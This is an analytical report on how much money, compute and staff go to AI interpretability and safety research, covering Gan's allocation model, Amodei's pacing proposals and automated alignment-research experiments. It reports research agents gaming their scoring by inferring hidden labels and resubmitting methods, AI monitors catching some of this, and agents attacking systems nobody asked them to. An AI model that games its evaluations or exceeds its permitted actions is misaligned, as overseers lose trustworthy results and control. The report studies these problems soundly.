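The starting probability of 75% is an input from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" alongside an estimate that strict limits on risk could reduce it to 40%. Gan reads the 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share. This assumes that one year of ordinary safety research removes about 63% of H, the total risk. Gan acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive.

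If the starting probability is 25%, the same policy reduces it to 14%. H falls by about half in both cases, so in the model, front-loaded safety research roughly halves the total risk, whatever its starting level. But the size of the reduction depends on how productive safety research is. If it were a tenth as productive, the constant 15% share would reduce H by at most 5%, according to a rough calculation from Gan's equations, instead of 38%.

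The case for spending early also depends on lessons from weaker models applying fully to stronger ones. The AI Futures Project doubts this kind of reasoning and would rather gain time late in the process, when researchers have smarter AI systems to help them. Some interpretability methods have carried over from small models to frontier ones, but others may fail once models stop reasoning in words. Gan tests cases where knowledge transfers poorly and finds that they hardly change which policy is best. However, that test compares constant shares, so it provides little evidence about a schedule that cuts safety's share to 5% just as the models become most dangerous.

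In the model, a regulator that must set a share without knowing how safety research works loses up to 5.9 percentage points of risk reduction if safety research also speeds up capabilities, and at most 0.15 points if it doesn't. These figures assume the main budget and that customers can use all the chips that capability research frees. Interpretability research often advances both safety and capabilities, so the case with the larger potential loss applies to it.

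Where the extra computing power should come from is also sensitive to the estimates used. Gan finds that it should come from capability research if that research uses more than 64% of computing power, regardless of how many chips customers can use. Gan points out that at least 73% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 were for something other than paying customers, which favours taking the extra from research. But that 73% includes free users and safety work. Removing both leaves about 62%, just under the 64% threshold, and neither figure is precise enough to settle the question.

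The model also assumes a single company whose use of computing power is visible to everyone. It treats safety research as one activity, so it cannot be used to determine whether an extra chip would do more good in interpretability or in testing. Its percentages illustrate how the choices interact and are not forecasts.

### Amodei's case for gaining time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) focused more on time than on shares of compute or budgets. He called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack.

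He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good plan for the extra time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive or attack anyone competently, and he compares studying them for such risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models are a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, so an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among his proposed uses for the time, along with better operations, alignment and testing.

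The comparison with bacteria fits poorly with Gan's assumption about early research. If researchers could learn so little about today's models from those of 2023, they may also learn little from today's models about ones several steps further on. Amodei would presumably answer that current models already show the relevant behaviour, which is plausible for deception and sabotage but harder to establish for problems that nobody has seen yet.

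He does not propose reserving any resources for safety. A company could slow down and use the freed chips to serve customers, and its interpretability team would then have more time but no more resources. In Gan's model the extra time would still help, because half of the original rate of learning needs no reserved computing power. In practice it would help most with research limited by people's time, and least with experiments waiting for chips.

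The slowdowns offered so far are also much shorter than a year. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run at only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

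Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. He also prefers a cap on computing power for AI research and development to Amodei's approach of blocking models that lack adequate safeguards. A cap limits capabilities work directly but does not make a company use the remainder for safety. If the cap covered safety research too, it could shrink an interpretability team's allocation.

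### Objections and replies

Companies could meet a minimum share by relabelling work they already do. A project to make a model reason more reliably can pass as safety research, and managers would have an incentive to describe it that way if the minimum were large enough. The AI Futures Project proposes publication as a remedy. This weakens the motive to cheat but does not guarantee useful work, since a company could run expensive, pointless experiments and publish them all. Auditors could instead estimate how much each project would improve the company's own models, which the group considers a competitive alternative to publication.

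Outsiders cannot enforce the boundary between safety research and other research by counting papers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds a steady fall in safety's share of Anthropic's published research, but acknowledges that the company may simply have started publishing more about its products. An auditor would need records of what the lab ran on its chips.

A second objection is that safety teams could not use the computing power. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic. A third of the company's research computing would come to about $17 million for each of them every six months, up from $3 million at the 6% share. Anthropic disputes the count and has since moved more than 100 people to safety projects, but even twice the staff would have over $8 million each. More chips would not ease a shortage of skilled researchers. A sudden increase would probably send money to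 whichever safety work uses the most chips, such as running monitors on every conversation.

Three reasonable measures could reduce this problem. A minimum that starts at 5% gives teams time to grow, and donated computing power could reach outside researchers who lack it. A share of the whole budget, as Bengio and his co-authors propose, lets a company pay for people instead of chips. None of these would guarantee more research into how AI systems work. A funder or regulator that wanted more of it would have to set a smaller minimum for it within the safety share and defend a definition of interpretability that researchers dispute.

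The third objection is that a company that adopts such a rule alone will fall behind its competitors. If the pace of progress depends on computing power as Gan assumes, cutting Anthropic's capabilities computing by 29% would slow its progress by about 16%. Voluntary promises have a poor record under competitive pressure. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* covers a case within the AI industry, in which Anthropic retreated from its promise to stop building models it could not keep safe.

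If every American company had to meet a legal minimum, none would be at a disadvantage to the others for reserving resources. The heads of several of these companies have supported some form of pacing. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow. The Institute for Progress suggests moving resources only after automated AI research crosses a defined risk threshold, so companies would not have to give up resources before then.

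China is the harder part of the objection. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. The AI Futures Project replies that American companies lead by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if they stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying them. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if its lead became too small. In Gan's main scenarios, policies that take computing power only from customers delay no capabilities. When customers' losses are limited to 11.5%, the best policies that also cut capability research delay no capability by more than about 1.2 months. The longest delay, five and a half months, comes with a limit six times as high. That is less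 than the year China would need to catch up, but it would use up most or all of a four-to-eight-month lead if China could keep advancing without American models to copy.

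## What limits the speed at which money produces understanding

A larger budget speeds up research only if someone can turn the money into experiments and trust the results. Outside the AI companies, a shortage of experienced researchers is probably the first limit on what extra interpretability funding can achieve, followed by restricted access to the most capable models. AI agents can now do some research tasks for about $22 an hour, which eases the shortage of people but makes checking the agents' work the slow stage. The two main experiments with such agents, published in April and August 2026, measured how well models learned or behaved, not how well anyone understood them.

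### The billion-dollar advice

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, has long wanted far more money for interpretability. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall advising a major foundation about a decade ago to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could work out how. The foundation did not, and they say they would still give the same advice.

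They thought interpretability would be easier to expand than MIRI's own, more unusual research, because established researchers with credentials that a foundation recognises could move into it quickly if paid enough, and a grant-maker could tell good work from bad.

The phrase "if it could work out how" leaves open the field's absorptive capacity, which is how much more it can spend in a given time before the extra money stops producing useful work. The table gives a rough estimate of how long the field would take to spend an extra $1 billion on new researchers at three rates of growth. The estimate starts from the 82 interpretability researchers counted outside Anthropic and the $1.3 million a year available for each. The slowest rate is the one at which technical safety staff have grown since 2010.

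| Yearly growth in researchers | New researchers by the third year | Time to spend an extra $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 63 | Just over seven years |
| 50% | 195 | Just over four years |
| 100% | 574 | Just under three years |

A funder could spend the money faster by raising salaries or buying more chips for each person, but would get less research per dollar unless pay or chips were limiting the work. Spread over the decade since MIRI gave its advice, $1 billion would have been $100 million a year, close to the $107 million that philanthropists, Goodfire and governments now appear to spend together. The field could therefore probably absorb $1 billion over ten years but not in one.

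Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be to tackle the big problems in AI, and they do not think a billion dollars would be enough to close that gap. Their standard for understanding is the chess program Deep Blue, whose engineers could have fully explained what every number in it meant.

They do praise one demonstration, by the research lab Transluce in 2024. A language model had answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce found that activations associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses were unusually strong while the model answered. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that the same mistake would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

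If understanding grew in proportion to spending, a field 1/50th of the way to understanding AI systems would need 50 times everything spent on it so far. Even if past spending totaled only one year at today's estimated $460 million, which is surely too low, that would be $23 billion. A field 1/5,000th of the way would need $2.3 trillion. No funder could pay that, so if the pessimistic guess is right, money will help only if it leads to better methods rather than wider use of current ones. The fractions are guesses, and so is the pair's estimate that interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as capabilities work in early 2025. The headcounts described earlier suggest 1% to 2%.

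### Finding and training people

Anthropic has plenty of money but still reports a shortage of people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment research, and that they have far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Their claim is about alignment as a whole, and they have an interest in automating the work, but a lack of funds is unlikely to explain the shortage.

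Newcomers are easier to find. Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, partly because its skills are also useful in well-paid engineering jobs. Amodei suggests recruiting from other sciences too, especially neuroscience, since data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains.

Experienced supervisors are probably scarcer, although nobody seems to have counted them. Suppose, as an invented example, that each supervisor trains three people at a time and each trainee needs two years before supervising others. If everyone stays, one supervisor becomes four in two years, so the number doubles each year. If two of every three trainees leave for other work, one supervisor becomes two in the same period, and growth falls to about 41% a year. A foundation cannot shorten the two years by much, but it can speed up growth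 by paying enough to keep more of the people it has already paid to train.

### Computing power and access to models

Recent alignment experiments on small models fit Amodei's point that many parts of interpretability do not need huge computing resources. Wen's group chose models small enough that each training run took less than two hours. A university team can fit probes or trace circuits in models of that size for a modest sum.

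The team runs into difficulty when it tries to check whether its finding holds for a frontier model. Money buys chips but not the parameters of a closed model, and a shared server like the National Deep Inference Fabric helps only with models whose owners agree to put them there. Even Anthropic's fellowship programme, which produced both of the automated-research experiments, uses models with downloadable parameters for all its projects, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). To try a method on a commercial model, the April team had to use Anthropic's production systems, which an outside group could not have done. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

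These limits rank differently inside a company, where researchers can examine the newest models but their experiments compete for chips with customer use and model training. Outside donors can therefore help most by funding pay and computing for small models, while only developers can grant access to the newest ones.

### Choosing a method

A well-funded team can still spend years on the wrong method. In a 2024 discussion of the post *a rocket interpretability analogy* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter attributed interpretability's popularity to its well-defined projects and quick feedback. The same person often argues that alignment researchers search where it is easiest to look rather than where the answers are likely to be.

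Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders give that worry some support. A grant-maker watching the reconstruction error fall would have seen steady progress. MIRI's belief that outsiders can easily recognise good interpretability research therefore looks too optimistic, at least for research judged by its own internal measures. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University site, recommends studying problems that matter instead of only toy problems chosen to show off a method. Funders could judge the results of such work more easily, although the results would be harder to obtain.

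### Nine agents and one supervision problem

If people are scarce, AI agents might do some of their work. Wen's group gave nine agents, built from Claude Opus 4.6, an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples for a stronger one and makes mistakes, much as people might when supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The question is how much of the strong model's ability survives the bad teaching. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

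PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing power and model use. They wrote their own code, ran experiments and shared results on a forum.

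The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two people were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them partly tune their methods to the test set. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. The $18,000 cost is still remarkably low, since it would pay a senior researcher for a few weeks at most.

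The best method carried over to other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. Accounts differ slightly on which method Anthropic tried on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic says it used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say the method had scored 0.78, well below the best. Anthropic may therefore never have tested the best method at full scale.

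The experiment was about supervision, but one of the agents' methods used an interpretability tool. Without using any labels, it trained probes on the strong model's internal representations to find a direction that separated true answers from false ones. It then used that direction to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust and, with further steps, scored 0.93. The score did not show how the model represents truth, and an agent would have received no extra reward for working that out. The researchers warn that if agents optimise only for results, "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing".

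### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was broader. It covered ten failures, including deception, flattering agreement with users, power-seeking and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules. For each failure, five agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety tests.

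The score for each test was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that training had closed. A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, had closed half the gap. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, so an agent scored zero overall if any one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

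On all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn the tests. However, "mitigated" failures were only reduced. In two repeat runs of the full system on flattering agreement, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to perfect behaviour.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and averaged two and a half years' experience. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method did better than the researchers' ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' advantage.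 If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of two percentage points, the top score would on average be about five points too high.

These results concern behaviour, and a behavioural score cannot fully show whether a model that stops lying in the tests has become more honest or has learned a narrower rule. Interpretability did contribute to the jailbreak methods. Many of them edited an internal direction, linked to refusing requests, that earlier researchers had found by studying how models refuse. The agents used this existing understanding to improve behaviour, but adding to it was not part of their task.

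The most important gap is that the agents were not tested on unknown failures. They need a benchmark to improve against, and nobody can write one for behaviour that has not been seen. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements last after long reinforcement learning on other tasks. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests the approach can work on a commercial model, but the score covered only the same ten failures.

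### Checking the results

Automation changes which human skills are scarce. In the April experiment, people chose the problem and built the scoring system, and the agents did nearly everything else. The agents progressed faster when each began from a different, loosely worded direction, and did worse when people prescribed every step. In August, starting from a researcher's specific idea made no difference. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Designing evaluations requires experienced researchers, so agents may replace much of what a junior researcher does while demand for supervisors stays high.

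The agents' cheating shows why evaluations are hard to design. On one set of mathematics problems in the April experiment, an agent found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Others worked out the hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The August study hid more of its data and used AI monitors to read the agents' code. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and may have missed others. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

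Checking all 1,601 methods by hand, at four hours each, would take one expert about 6,400 hours, or more than three years. At the $150 an hour that the study paid its human researchers, this would cost nearly $1 million. In practice, people need to check only the best methods, and Wen's group spent far less time verifying the agents' ideas than it would have spent producing them. The group expects verification to become harder as the ideas grow less familiar.

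*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse outcome than slow checking, in which an automated programme produces convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. This could happen because much alignment research consists of loosely defined tasks that people find hard to supervise. Interpretability is especially vulnerable because researchers rarely have a correct explanation to compare with a new one.

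Some parts of the field have usable scores. For instance, researchers can score a written description of a neuron by how well it predicts when the neuron will fire, and agents could work to improve that score. But the agents' descriptions might still miss the rare exceptions that matter for safety. Spending on better tests of explanations would probably make automation more useful than spending on more agents would.

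### Whether automation helps capabilities more

Capabilities researchers can use the same agents, so cheaper research could widen the gap as easily as close it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, three of which would allow a direct comparison between safety and capabilities research. It notes that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, particularly if models try to hide misbehaviour.

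| GovAI metric | How it would compare the two | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Scores on safety tasks against scores on capabilities tasks | Existing tests mostly cover software engineering |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | How much AI adds to each kind of research | Expensive, and hard to repeat with equally skilled people |
| Staff surveys | Productivity gains reported by safety and other teams | People may misjudge their own gains |

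The survey is the easiest to carry out, and Anthropic has already run something like it. In March 2026 it asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a median answer of about four times as much, and adds that the true gain was probably somewhat lower. A single median for all the teams cannot show whether safety researchers gained less than their colleagues. Publishing the median for each team would take almost no extra work and would help answer the question.

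Other evidence suggests a larger gain for capabilities. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model, with a timer and fixed correctness checks. Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Few interpretability questions have such a clear measure of success. Chen and colleagues also expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because the harder failures could take days of agent activity to appear even once.

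Their own results point the other way for some safety work, since agents made quick progress wherever a good score existed. How measurable a task is may therefore matter more than whether it belongs to safety or capabilities. A standard formula shows the effect. If AI can do a fraction f of the work k times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

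1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose AI can do 80% of capabilities research but only 50% of interpretability research, and speeds up that work tenfold in both fields. Capabilities research would then go 3.6 times as fast and interpretability research 1.8 times as fast. With budgets unchanged, a spending ratio of 1 to 72 would become about 1 to 141 in effective effort. If better tests let AI do 80% of interpretability research as well, the ratio would return to 1 to 72. These percentages are invented, but GovAI's first two metrics could help replace them with real ones. The GovAI researchers list interpretability among the tasks that still need more evaluations.

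### Whether interpretability makes models more capable

Some people in AI safety object to a large increase in interpretability funding because a developer who understands a model can also improve it. *A rocket interpretability analogy* compares the field to the American space programme and argues that the programme's budget owed much to the military value of rockets. It says interpretability has strong potential to increase capabilities and is not enough to make AI safe.

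One commenter said that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened anyway. Another thought interpretability had influenced capabilities indirectly, because Chris Olah's research had shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks. They compared this to the way a good linear algebra textbook improves later work without getting credit for any particular result. The first commenter doubted that the most important intuitions had come from interpretability, but expected the field to become useful for capabilities as it improved.

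The evidence since 2024 strengthens the objection but does not settle it. According to the Stanford essay, the best interpretability techniques tend to be those that can directly improve models. In the April experiment, a probe-based method helped a strong model learn from poor labels, which would be useful for building products as well as for supervision. But another of the agents' methods showed no clear benefit in the production trial, and a technique that improves a small model in a test is still far from a major advance.

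The difference in scale also limits the danger that research into how AI systems work will speed up capabilities. At $460 million, all such research costs about 1.4% of what three leading developers are estimated to spend on research compute. If a funder doubled the $460 million, each extra dollar would have to advance capabilities about seven times as much as a dollar spent on them directly to match the effect of a 10% increase in the developers' spending. Routine work such as labelling neurons is unlikely to do that, but a basic insight into how networks learn could, and such insights are what the field most needs.

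### Whether commercial motives pay for it

If companies fund interpretability mainly because it improves their products, extra funding from them may not produce more of the research that safety requires. Commenters on the rocket post also disagreed about companies' motives. One doubted that commercial promise brings mechanistic interpretability much more funding, and guessed that directly commercial reasons account for less than half the funding of company staff who work on preventing an AI takeover. Another saw a less direct motive, arguing that interpretability projects train young researchers in skills that AI companies want and are easy for companies to evaluate when hiring. Both relied largely on personal impressions.

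The commercial motive is now easier to document. Amodei has told competitors that Anthropic will seek a "unique advantage" from interpretability and that they should invest more if they want to prevent it. He cites mortgage lending as a market where opaque models are kept out because the law requires explanations for decisions. Goodfire's investors put in $200 million and presumably expect a return. This doesn't show that Anthropic's interpretability team exists mainly for profit, since the company has also published work with no obvious customer and recently steered the team towards urgent safety problems.

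Commercial money has one advantage in speed. A company can give a new researcher chips, engineers and access to its latest model in the first week, while a university group may spend a year obtaining chips and engineers and never get access to the model. But a lender that needs to explain why it refused a mortgage wants a reliable account of that one decision. It has little reason to pay for a search for deception that may find nothing, or for a test that could show its supplier's explanations are wrong.
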